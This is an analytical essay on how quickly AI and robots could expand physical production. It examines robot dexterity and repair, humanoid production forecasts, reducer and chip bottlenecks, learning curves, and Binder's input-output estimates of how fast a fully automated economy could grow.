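His next premise is that machines are already good enough. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. Hands need not be perfect either, because amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, which is two rigid fingers with no sense of touch. Chen and colleagues' simulation is good evidence for the premise. Human operators using the same arms succeeded almost nine times as often as the best model, so most of the gap must come from control. But the operators still failed 36 percent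 of the tasks that required precision, their worst category, which suggests that the arms or the remote controls limited them. The simulation also doesn't account for wear on the arms.

Binder also expects machine labour to be cheap. He calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Digit costs about $220,000 including installation, plus $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. It would pay for itself in nearly a year if it worked day and night at a person's pace. That would still be an excellent investment, so the price is less of a problem than the assumption that one robot can replace one worker.

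### Touch, repairs and unwritten knowledge

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate whether humanoid robots are held back by their brains or their bodies. Cotra leans towards brains, which she thinks also held back self-driving cars. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, thinks the bodies are also far from ready. They disagree by decades about when AI could maintain itself without people.

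Lee observes that dancing is fairly easy for a robot, whereas picking something up without crushing it takes the right amount of force. A human hand has a huge number of touch sensors for this. Clara Collier, who interviewed them, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack even the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot's touch. One reply is that robots can use other senses, as self-driving cars make up for imperfect cameras with radar and lasers. Figure has put touch sensors and palm cameras in its latest humanoid and says the robot can pick out individual pills. Such a demonstration shows that the sensors can work, but not how often the robot drops the pill.

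Better software does less for Lee's other worry, repairs. A human body can work for decades and heal from small injuries, but a robot whose elbow motor fails every week would be useless to most employers, however good its software. Lee's favourite example is Starship, a company whose delivery robots are little more than boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour. Six years before the debate, they seemed to work well and looked likely to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee says he doesn't know exactly why, but suspects a mixture of repairs, human labour and thin profits. If thin profits are the main reason, the example is weak evidence about robots that build chip factories, where the rewards would be far larger.

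Rare errors add up in long jobs. If a job has 50 steps and each succeeds 98 percent of the time, the whole job succeeds only 36 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds 95 percent of the time. Lee recalls that ten years ago the self-driving car company Waymo already handled 99 percent of cases correctly, but nobody could predict how long the remaining errors would take to remove.

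He therefore expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99 percent of a job while a person does the rest, such as carrying a box of parts to a robot bolted to the floor. People would still be needed in many different places, for example at a mine in Chile when a machine jams, or up a telephone pole. Cotra hopes that general-purpose robots will take over this kind of work, much as language models learned coding, conversation and history at around the same time. The low scores on unpractised tasks suggest that robots are not yet that general.

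Another obstacle is tacit knowledge, which people have but never wrote down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and only the machines and textbooks remained, restarting the world's chip factories could take decades, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know which settings keep a particular machine working properly. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on that knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

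Recording the workers is an obvious way to start. Reed told Transformer that even if every TSMC employee wore a camera and explained their work aloud, the first attempt would take months of recordings and still fail. He expects many such frictions to add several years to the process. Lee's thought experiment is a good test of whether AI could survive without people, but it is too severe for a growing economy in which the experts are still at work and can answer questions. Tacit knowledge would slow automation in such an economy but not block it.

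### AI as the foreman

AI could also direct people to do physical work. In Forethought's research note on the industrial explosion, Davidson and Hadshar describe workers who wear a phone with a camera and microphone so that an AI can watch and advise them as they work. The AI could also redesign whole production processes and coordinate many people on a complicated project. Something like this has already happened on a small scale at Ginkgo's laboratory, where people bought and prepared ingredients that GPT-5 had proposed.

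Lee agrees that the arrangement would be possible in theory, at least a decade before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, but he hopes people would refuse to live that way. He also thinks an AI-run society would need tens of millions of people to keep it going, though Cotra can imagine a later stage in which millions of robots need only thousands of people.

Davidson and Hadshar multiply three factors to estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold. The table shows their values alongside a more cautious set.

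| Source of the gain | Davidson and Hadshar | Basis of their figure | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average | 1.5 |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average | 1.5 |
| More manual workers | 2 | Office workers move to manual work | 1.6 |
| **Product** | **12, given as about 10** | | **3.6** |

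Rounding 12 down to 10 makes little difference, because the factors are so uncertain. Davidson and Hadshar infer them from existing differences between workers and between firms. A more direct test would give AI guidance to half of a company's manual workers and compare their output with that of the other half.

For individual workers, a factor of 2 is the top of the range Davidson and Hadshar cite, and it assumes that AI could bring the average worker up to the level of the very best. Advice through an earpiece can teach a worker a better method, but it can't give them more strength or steadier hands. Davidson and Hadshar also cite American labourers' wages of $13 to $26 an hour, but this is weak support for a factor of 2, since the top of that range is only a third above its midpoint. They argue for rounding the figures up because AI might find methods that no worker uses today.

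The factor of 3 for organisations is the least certain. Part of a top firm's lead may come from newer machines, a better location or a product that sells at a high price, and competitors cannot gain these advantages through better management. The best firms may also hire the best workers, in which case multiplying 2 by 3 counts some of the gain twice. The cautious value of 1.5 assumes that AI closes a quarter of the gap.

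Moving every office worker into manual work would roughly double the manual workforce. Jones and Tonetti suppose that cognitive work earns half of all pay. If cognitive workers also earn more on average than manual workers, they make up less than half of the workforce, so moving all of them would not quite double the number of manual workers. The new workers would also need equipment. If labour has a weight of two thirds in production and the stock of machines stays the same, twice as many workers produce only 2^(2/3), or about 1.6, times as much. The shortfall would be smaller in workshops that are empty at night, because a second shift could use the same tools, but a chip factory that already runs around the clock could not add a shift.

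Even the cautious product of 3.6 equals 43 years of growth at 3 percent. But the gains would arrive at different times. Better advice and planning could start as soon as AI was good enough to provide them, and a company would need little more than phones and software. Office workers would move to physical work only after AI had taken over most of their jobs, which would happen much later than the automation of AI research. In the meantime, AI-directed crews could build the first robot factories. But growth from directing people can't compound as it might with robots, which could build more robots.

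## Production records: how fast robots, chips and power supply can grow

A robot that could do most manual work would change little until factories had made millions of copies. Manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Counterpoint Research data in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, more than three times the 2025 figure.

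Few of these robots do industrial work. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts manufacturing at 13 percent of shipments in the first half of the year and warehousing at 5 percent, about 4,000 robots in total. Most of the others went to research and entertainment, and that demand is a poor guide to what would happen if robots became useful to most employers.

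Market researchers expect growth to slow. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 humanoids in 2030. Smart Analytics Global, another research firm, expects half a million, according to GDN Online.

### Epoch AI's ranges for 2030

Denain and Rivière estimated how far production could exceed such forecasts if robots suddenly became much more capable. Their April 2026 report for Epoch AI describes a scenario in which robots become able to do most manual tasks at the end of 2027, and demand and funding become practically unlimited. They estimate the yearly rate of production that the world could reach by the end of 2030 if people still ran everything, with no robots building robots and no superintelligent AI directing the work.

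| Kind of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 | Clearly achievable yearly rate, end of 2030 | Higher but plausible | Very hard to reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | Above 20 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |
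| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | – | – | – |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 98 months | – | – | – |

The estimates combine two methods. The first is based on how fast production of other goods grew after a sudden rise in demand. For example, American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year during it, so the yearly multiplier rose by a factor of 2.2. For Soviet tanks the factor was 1.4. Denain and Rivière take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases. This range excludes American synthetic rubber, where the factor was above 4, and the small drones used in Ukraine, where it was 1.2.

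Applied to robots, this range gives doubling times of 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots and 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots. It implies combined production of 150 to 600 million drones and wheeled robots a year by the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière give no 2030 figure for arms, but doubling every 10 to 16 months from the end of 2027 would bring production to roughly 3 to 8 million arms a year by then.

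Denain and Rivière assume that humanoid production will have reached 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. To reach 5 to 15 million a year by the end of 2030, it would then have to double every six to eight months. A doubling time of 10 to 16 months sometimes appears beside the 5 to 15 million figure, but it does not apply to humanoids and would bring production to only 1 to 2.4 million a year by the same date.

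The 5 to 15 million is the number of humanoids that the supply of one component, the reducer, could support after the rise in demand, rather than a forecast. The second method adds up the time needed for factories as well as parts, and gives the lower ranges in the table.

### What urgency achieved in wartime

The conversion of American industry in the Second World War is a good test of how fast factories can switch to a new product when money hardly matters. Car makers switched their plants to military vehicles and aircraft. Fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year, doubling about every eight months, compared with every three years before. Growth at these rates lasted for years, then output dropped sharply as soon as demand disappeared.

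If humanoid production grew 2.8-fold a year from 200,000, it would reach about 4.4 million by the end of 2030. That is a little below the plausible range in the table and more than eight times IDC's forecast.

Denain and Rivière's first method gives a much higher figure for humanoids, 10 to 30 million a year, because it multiplies the wartime acceleration by an already very high growth rate, a doubling every nine months. To reach the top of that range, production would have to grow about 5.5-fold a year for three years. None of their historical cases grew that fast. The fastest, synthetic rubber, grew 4.65-fold a year from almost nothing, and still took four years to become an industry despite enormous government spending. The lower ranges, from factories and parts, are easier to believe.

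Governments at war can also order a company to change what it makes, which may have mattered as much as money. In the LessWrong discussion *How quickly could robots scale up*, one contributor suggests that early profit margins of 90 to 99 percent could be a comparable incentive, but concedes that coordination was probably better in wartime.

Tesla's plant in Fremont, California, gives some idea of how fast a car factory can be converted in peacetime. At the beginning of 2026, Elon Musk announced that Tesla would phase out two car models and use their space there to build its humanoid robot, Optimus. By October, early production had begun. Tesla designed the line for a million robots a year, but Musk said that reaching this rate would take at least another year, as Fred Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*. Getting from the announcement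 to early production took about as long as the six to ten months that Denain and Rivière allow for converting an American car plant. Reaching full output will take longer, partly because Tesla is still changing the robot's design, especially the hands.

### Factories and scarce parts

A new factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months to build, though six to nine is possible. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial cars in eight months. In most Western countries, a new plant takes more than two years.

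This difference could matter a lot, because Chinese companies shipped more than 97 percent of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to GDN Online. In July, the US Federal Communications Commission announced plans to restrict imports of new foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots, according to the market research firm TrendForce. If those restrictions last, the American build-up would depend on slower construction at home or on converted car plants.

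Floor space and workers seem manageable. Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, some 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff. They base this on the factory where Agility makes its Digit robot, assuming that it reaches 6,000 robots a year. The factory now makes 150 to 500 a year, so the estimate depends on its output rising at least 12-fold without more floor space.

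Parts are a harder problem. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that Optimus has about 10,000 parts and that the weakest link in the supply chain determines how many robots Tesla can finish. Most kinds of parts are plentiful. For instance, the world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, so a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 percent of them.

The first part to run short would be the high-precision reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little force, and the reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. In Denain and Rivière's reference design, a humanoid needs six planetary reducers for joints such as the thighs and four cycloidal ones for joints such as the elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids a year if none went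 to other uses.

| Part | Humanoids a year that present world output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

Planned expansion would double reducer output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. Denain and Rivière think a sudden rise in demand could instead bring a 10- to 30-fold increase, because factories can make reducers without the clean rooms that chips require and Chinese suppliers are already investing heavily. Their estimate is a judgement rather than a measured growth rate. Multiplying today's limit of 500,000 humanoids by that increase gives the 5 to 15 million.

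The reference design has simple hands. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand, and if most of the industry adopted such hands, each robot could need three times as many reducers. The figure of 5 to 15 million would then fall to 1.7 to 5 million. But many warehouse and factory jobs don't need such dexterous fingers, and better software sometimes makes up for a simple gripper.

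Machine tools are one reason suppliers can't expand at once. Humanoid.guide (2026), a commercial industry report, identifies thread grinding, which shapes the precision screws in a robot's limbs, as the tightest limit on capacity through 2027 or 2028, and gives lead times of up to 14 months. It also reports that one precision grinding machine makes only six to eight wave generators (the central part of a strain wave reducer) a day. If each robot has 12 such reducers, a machine running every day of the year could supply about 200 humanoids. A million humanoids would require nearly 5,000 machines.

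A different manufacturing process could remove this limit. The German supplier Schaeffler regards precision machining as a potential bottleneck for humanoids and is developing strain wave gearboxes that it forms instead of machining, according to The Robot Report. But a company has to qualify a new process and build a line for it before using it to make robot parts. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* identifies actuators as the largest cost in a humanoid and says they have one of the least developed groups of suppliers. Computers and batteries are much easier to obtain because the electronics and car industries already buy them in large quantities.

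Robot motors need strong magnets made with rare earth elements. In *The robot boom has a magnet problem*, Alden warns that magnet production and rare earth refining could limit robot output.

### A billion robots from car factories

Benjamin Todd reached a much higher number in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025). The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which weigh 135 billion kilograms in total at 1,500 kilograms each. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms. If all car factories switched to robots and produced half their current output by weight, they could make roughly a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. Converting only half of the factories would still give half a billion a year.

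This calculation's weakness is that a kilogram of robot contains far more precision parts than a kilogram of car. A billion humanoids of Denain and Rivière's design would need 6 billion planetary reducers, which is 2,000 times present output. Car factories could supply buildings, presses and trained workers, but they don't have spare machines for grinding the gears in those reducers.

A reader of Todd's essay objects that the factory itself is rarely the bottleneck. A large car plant depends on several layers of suppliers, often spread over a whole region, and stops when one delivery fails. Robots would also need testing and calibration, joint by joint. He expects the expansion to take 20 years because these robots are still built by hand. His point about suppliers agrees with Denain and Rivière's evidence, but 20 years looks too pessimistic, since Counterpoint Research credits one Chinese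 company, AgiBot, with about 9,700 humanoids in six months.

Todd acknowledges that expanding robot production could take much longer without car factories. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if production doubled every year. He guesses that superintelligent AI could make this growth two to ten times faster than past industrial growth.

Todd's five years and Denain and Rivière's three are closer than they first appear. If production reached 15 million a year after three years and kept doubling every six months, it would reach 240 million a year after five, a quarter of Todd's figure. But that would require almost everything to go right with reducers for the first three years and no new shortage in the next two.

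### Chips and electricity

Robots and the data centres that would train and direct them both need processors, and chip factories take much longer to expand than robot factories. TSMC takes three to five years from the start of construction to bring a factory to full output. At that pace, a chip factory ordered at the end of 2027 would reach full output between the end of 2030 and the end of 2032, too late to contribute much to Denain and Rivière's estimates. Until then, robot makers would have to compete for chips from factories already built or under construction.

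New buyers of AI chips would face rich competitors. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) notes in November that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and that spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Relieving the shortage would take more lithography machines and memory as well as new buildings. Only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits, and the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need comes from separate factories with their own construction times. Doubling the number of lithography machines without doubling the supply of memory would not double the output of AI chips.

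Electricity would probably limit data centres before it limited robots. Todd estimates that an Optimus uses 0.3 kilowatts. Ten million of them running continuously would use 3 gigawatts, about as much as three large nuclear reactors produce. A billion would use 300 gigawatts, a little under a tenth of the electricity the world now generates. Making the robots and their materials would take additional energy.

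A large data centre cannot open until it has a grid connection, generating capacity and transformers. A developer can avoid a long wait for the grid by installing gas turbines on site, but only a few companies make large turbines, so the developer has to wait for those instead. Manufacturers usually build large transformers to order, so it is hard to stockpile them for sudden demand. If the first doubling of electricity generation took four years, as in Binder's model, power supply would grow at a pace closer to that of chip factories than that of robot assembly.

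### Learning curves

So far, people have done the building. Once robots do it, growth depends on how much robot labour and equipment it takes to make another robot, and this cost falls with experience. Engineers describe the fall with a learning curve, also called Wright's law. If Q is the number of units made so far, the cost of the next one is

cost = c · Q^(−b)

where c is the cost of the first unit and b measures how fast people learn. Each doubling of Q cuts the cost by the same percentage, and the cost halves after 1/b doublings.

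Todd uses a 20 percent fall in cost for each doubling of production, the figure for solar energy. A thousandfold increase in production is about ten doublings, and 0.8 to the tenth power is about 0.11, so a robot that cost $100,000 would come down to about $10,000. In other industries, he finds falls of 5 to 40 percent per doubling.

According to Davidson and Hadshar, production has to double about 0.2 times for the cost of computer chips to halve, and 1 to 2.5 times for the cost of other hardware to halve.

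| Fall in cost per doubling of production | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.2 | Computer chips, Davidson and Hadshar |
| 50% | 1 | Other hardware, fast end, Davidson and Hadshar |
| 24% | 2.5 | Other hardware, slow end, Davidson and Hadshar |
| 20% | 3.1 | Solar energy, Todd |
| 5% | 13.5 | Slowest industries, Todd |

The figure for chips shows a problem with the method. Doubling production can't by itself make companies 97 percent better at making chips. Chip companies also spent decades on research while production grew, and the curve includes all of that progress as if it came from experience. If robot production doubled every few months, there would be much less time for research between doublings. AI could do the thinking faster, but engineers would still need time to test whether a new gear wears out.

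If making a robot takes half as much robot labour and equipment, the same number of robots can make new ones twice as fast. A learning curve can therefore turn steady growth into accelerating growth. Davidson and Hadshar judge that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled.

Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months.

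| Doublings | Time for each | Time for all three | Total time elapsed | Number of robots compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 12 months | 3 years | 3 years | 8 times |
| 4–6 | 6 months | 1.5 years | 4.5 years | 64 times |
| 7–9 | 3 months | 0.75 years | 5.25 years | 512 times |
| 10–12 | 6.5 weeks | 0.375 years | 5.6 years | 4,096 times |
| 13–15 | 3 weeks | 0.19 years | 5.8 years | 32,768 times |

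Each step takes half as long as the one before, so the total never passes six years:

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 3 / (1 − ½) = 6

By the end of the sixth year the number of robots would be infinite. In general, if the first doubling takes T years and the growth rate doubles after every k doublings, the number becomes infinite after 2kT years. With a first doubling of one year, Davidson and Hadshar's range of one to five doublings gives two to ten years. If cost fell by only 5 percent per doubling, it would take 27 years. Half of the total time passes during the first k doublings, so the total depends more on the early years, when robots are scarce and expensive, than on the top speed.

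More capable AI could shorten the series by learning more from each robot. If it learned ten times as much as people do, it would start with the equivalent of about three extra doublings of experience. In the example, the growth rate would be twice as high from the beginning, and the total would fall from six years to about three. Learning might also stay faster at every later stage, shortening the series further, or it could slow down once the design was close to the best the technology allowed.

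### What ends the series

Nothing physical can double infinitely many times, so the acceleration has to stop eventually, and energy is one limit. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy use about 3,000-fold, which is between 11 and 12 doublings. If the economy in the example started at today's size, and its energy use grew in step with the number of robots, it would reach this limit after about five and a half years. Solar power from space could allow a further billionfold increase, but only after industry had developed there.

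Today's chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the energy efficiency of this type of chip could improve about 200-fold. Erasing a bit always requires a minimum amount of energy, which by their rough figures limits conventional computing to about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about three million times the present level.

Construction time would probably slow growth much earlier than either. Suppose that robots double every seven weeks but need chips from fabs that take two years to build. In two years the number of robots would double about 15 times, growing roughly 30,000-fold. To have enough chips by then, someone would have to start building 30,000 times today's fab capacity now, with today's machines and workers. Growth that fast isn't possible until construction takes weeks, or until robots can manage with parts that factories can make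 quickly.

Animals are a common benchmark for the top speed of self-replication. A fruit fly grows from egg to adult in about ten days, and a female can lay several hundred eggs, so with unlimited food a population can double every two or three days. Rats can double about every seven weeks. Both are complete machines with sensors, muscles and a control system, so physics allows something that complex to copy itself in days or weeks.

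But rats eat protein, fat and sugar that other organisms have already assembled, and they need no copper mine or chip factory. A fairer comparison would include the fields that grow their grain, which produce a crop once or twice a year. Larger animals also tend to breed more slowly, with flies breeding faster than rats and rats much faster than elephants. A humanoid robot weighs about as much as a person, and people take more than a decade to mature.

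One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued for small robots, saying that most manufacturing steps get faster as machines shrink. He estimated that robots a quarter of the usual size could copy themselves in five weeks if their software were as clever as a human machinist. At that pace, the thirty doublings needed to turn one robot into a billion would take about three years, though he allows about five years. Nobody has built such a robot, and the estimate depends on whether small machines could make all of their own parts, including the chips.

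Another commenter expects production of a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. From the 2026 rate of roughly 54,000 a year, that would take 14 doublings, one every three and a half to four weeks, which is faster than a well-fed rat colony grows. The expansion would have to start with grinding machines, which take up to 14 months to arrive.

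## Input-output accounts: how fast a fully automated economy could double

Denain and Rivière counted the parts and factories needed for robots, but those factories depend on suppliers throughout industry. For example, a machine that grinds gears for robots contains steel, motors and electronics, which other machines have to make. An input-output table covers these supply chains by recording what every industry in a country buys from every other.

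The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Binder recounts that military planners then used it to study how fast industry could rearm for a war with the Soviet Union. The same tables can help estimate how fast factories could produce more factories if robots did all the work.

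### An economy with two industries

A hypothetical economy makes only machines and materials. Producing one machine a year uses up 0.4 units of materials and requires one installed machine. Producing one unit of materials a year uses up 0.2 units of materials and requires 1.5 installed machines. Labour is free, nothing wears out and nobody consumes anything.

Suppose this economy makes 100 machines a year. The machine industry needs 40 units of materials. The materials industry has to make 50 units to supply them, because it uses 10 itself. Materials output is therefore half of machine output.

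To build 100 machines a year, the machine industry needs 100 installed machines and the materials industry needs 75. An economy with these 175 machines therefore grows at a continuous rate of 100/175, or 0.57 a year. It doubles in 0.693/0.57 years, or about 1.2 years.

If a tenth of the machines in the example wore out each year, 17.5 of the 100 new ones would be replacements, and growth would fall to 0.47. If instead there were no wear and every machine ran for twice as many hours, the economy would need half as many machines for the same output, and growth would double to 1.14. The calculation does not include labour, which is why the result is so much higher than any growth rate in history.

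The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest steady growth rate for any number of industries. Let x be the list of what each industry produces in a year. The calculation then needs three tables:

- A gives the goods each industry uses up per unit of its output, such as the electricity in a tonne of aluminium.
- B gives the equipment and buildings each industry must have installed per unit of yearly output.
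- D gives the yearly replacement of equipment and buildings that wear out, again per unit of output.

If the economy reinvests everything, its output has to equal the sum of three uses:

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

The last term is new capital, since an economy growing at rate g has to enlarge its installed stock at that rate. This is a generalized eigenvalue problem, and a theorem guarantees a single highest growth rate at which every industry's output is positive, called the Von Neumann growth rate. The solution also gives the mix of industries that can sustain this rate, which in the example is two machines for every unit of materials.

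### The calculation for 398 American industries

Binder (2026) solved this equation with official US data in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis takes so long to assemble the tables that the latest full set describes 2017. Binder used data on 398 industries, including the equipment and buildings they hold and how fast these wear out. He added roads, water systems and public power plants, which brought total capital to about $34 trillion.

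With free labour and factories running as they do now, the growth rate is 0.61 a year, which is close to doubling every year. Binder then adds the complications one at a time.

| What the calculation includes | Factories run as now | Full capacity in existing shifts | Round the clock, with stops for maintenance | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
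| Robots and computing as well | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and fuel as well | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery lags as well | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption as well | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

He expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns. Before consumption, it would grow at 0.59 to 0.95 a year and double in 14 to 9 months. After consumption, the range is 0.32 to 0.57, or a doubling every 2.2 to 1.2 years. The fastest growth rate in each range is a theoretical limit, because no factory runs 168 hours a week without stopping to cool down or change a cutting tool.

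Robots and computing matter surprisingly little in the table. In Binder's model, a $30,000 robot works almost continuously and replaces about four full-time workers, who together earn around $280,000 a year. For computing, he uses Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 operations per second is probably enough to match a human brain. On that estimate, a server with eight AI chips could replace about 130 workers, and it costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre.

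On 9 May 2026, Binder made the assumptions about robots and computing more realistic, which lowered the growth rates moderately. The rates are still uncertain by more than the revision changed them. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, growth in the round-the-clock case falls from 0.79 to 0.46. The price of Agility's Digit robot is within that pessimistic case, provided the robot could work at a person's pace around the clock.

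The computing assumption is the less certain of the two, since Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. Replacing 160 million workers, roughly the American workforce, would take 1.2 million of Binder's servers and cost about $520 billion. If replacing each worker took a hundred times as much computing, the servers would cost $52 trillion, about the value of all fixed assets in the United States. Binder concedes that a requirement a thousand times higher could slow growth considerably, but he expects costs to keep falling. His claim that machine labour is cheap therefore depends on AI systems not being much less efficient than brains.

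Other rich countries give similar results. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 OECD countries, not including China, using coarser tables with 45 industries. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data are unreliable, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54.

### Metals, oil and the switch to electricity

Fast growth would force mines into poorer deposits, where producing a tonne of metal means digging up and crushing more rock. Copper is the most important case. The ore that miners dig contained about 2 percent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 percent today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so an economy with twice as much of everything would need about as much new copper as people have mined in all of history. Binder estimates that the ore would then contain about 0.37 percent copper, and that mining a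 tonne of copper would take 1.4 times as much capital as it does today. For an economy ten times today's size, the estimates are about 0.15 percent copper and 3.3 times as much capital.

Below a copper grade of roughly 0.1 percent, copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock instead of in separate mineral grains, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Before mining such rock, industry could replace much of the copper with aluminium, which conducts 61 percent as well but weighs a third as much. Aluminium and iron are so abundant that a tenfold larger economy would raise their capital requirements by only about 40 percent.

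| Metal | Extra capital per tonne, economy 2 times as large | 5 times as large | 10 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron, aluminium | none | 20% | 40% |
| Copper | 40% | 100% | 230% |
| Nickel | 50% | 150% | 300% |
| Dysprosium (a rare earth for magnets) | 70% | 300% | 600% |

These increases are large for some metals but have little effect on the total, because mining is only a small part of what it takes to build factories. Binder calculates that realistic increases in the cost of metals would lower the growth rate by about 0.02. A particular product could still have problems that this average doesn't show. The magnets in robot motors may need dysprosium to withstand high temperatures, and to get it, miners must dig up 50 to 100 times as much of other material they may not want. But paying seven times as much for the metal matters little if it is a tiny part of the robot's price.

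Oil is a more serious problem. People have extracted about half of the recoverable oil, leaving about 1,500 billion barrels. Some of the oil already burned went into constructing today's buildings and machines. Binder uses that share to estimate that doubling the capital stock would take another 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and expanding it to five times its current size would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. So oil could support one doubling, perhaps nearly two, before the economy had to run on something else. Gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times as large. Coal would last longer, but Binder considers burning that much of it catastrophic for the climate.

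He also calculates how fast the economy could grow if everything ran on electricity from a single source, with costs projected for 2030. The rates are for factories running round the clock, before lags and consumption:

| Energy supply | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's cost | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas five times as capital-intensive | 0.58 | 14 months |
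| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of battery storage | 0.45 | 18 months |

These rates are well below the 0.70 in the earlier table, where Binder allowed for depletion and a new electricity system by doubling the capital that mining needs. If lags reduce the electric rates in the same proportion as they reduce 0.70, growth falls to about 0.38 to 0.42, and the economy doubles every 20 to 22 months. This is probably a better estimate for sustained growth with today's methods than the headline figure of about a year, because the cheap oil would last only the first doubling or two. In his August article, Binder puts the doubling time without fossil fuels "closer to two years than one".

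Even the electric figures are simplified, because they assume four hours of storage, which would not power a factory through a winter night. A grid that relied only on solar power would need more batteries and would grow more slowly. A real grid would combine several sources and could cost more or less than the one in the table.

### Time to build and output to consume

The steel and concrete in an unfinished factory don't yet add to output. At today's growth rates this delay sacrifices little growth, but if the economy doubles every ten months, materials tied up for two years could have been turned into more than four times as much capital elsewhere.

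Binder allows a delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. These delays are shorter than the construction times they represent because builders use materials gradually. If a factory takes a year to build, builders lay the foundations about a year before it opens and install the last cables only a few days before, so the average delay is about six months. With no delay for equipment, raising the delay for buildings from zero to six months lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.68, and a two-year delay lowers it to 0.49. Even at that rate, the economy would double in under a year and a half.

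The last row of Binder's main table adds consumption. He uses a standard formula by which a society chooses between consuming now and having more later:

growth rate = (g − ρ)/θ

Here g is the growth rate when all net output is reinvested, ρ measures how much people discount the future, and θ measures how strongly they prefer a steady standard of living to a poor present and a rich future. Values of ρ = 0.1 and θ = 1.5 reproduce his results. For g = 0.59, they give a growth rate of about 0.33, which means people reinvest slightly more than half of net output.

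The production data don't determine that share. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, but they would have a reason to invest more if machines could reproduce themselves in a year. Competition would add to the pressure to invest. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be more than twice as large after two years. But people who feared war or confiscation might prefer to spend their money while they could.

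### Getting there from today's economy

An economy can grow at the Von Neumann rate only with the right mix of industries, and the present mix is far from it. Machinery makes up 1.1 percent of American output today and would make up 17.1 percent in the fastest-growing economy. The share of construction would rise from 4.7 to 19.5 percent, and that of basic metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent. An economy that mostly produces services, such as those of restaurants, hospitals and shopping centres, cannot reinvest most of its output, because those services cannot be turned into steel mills.

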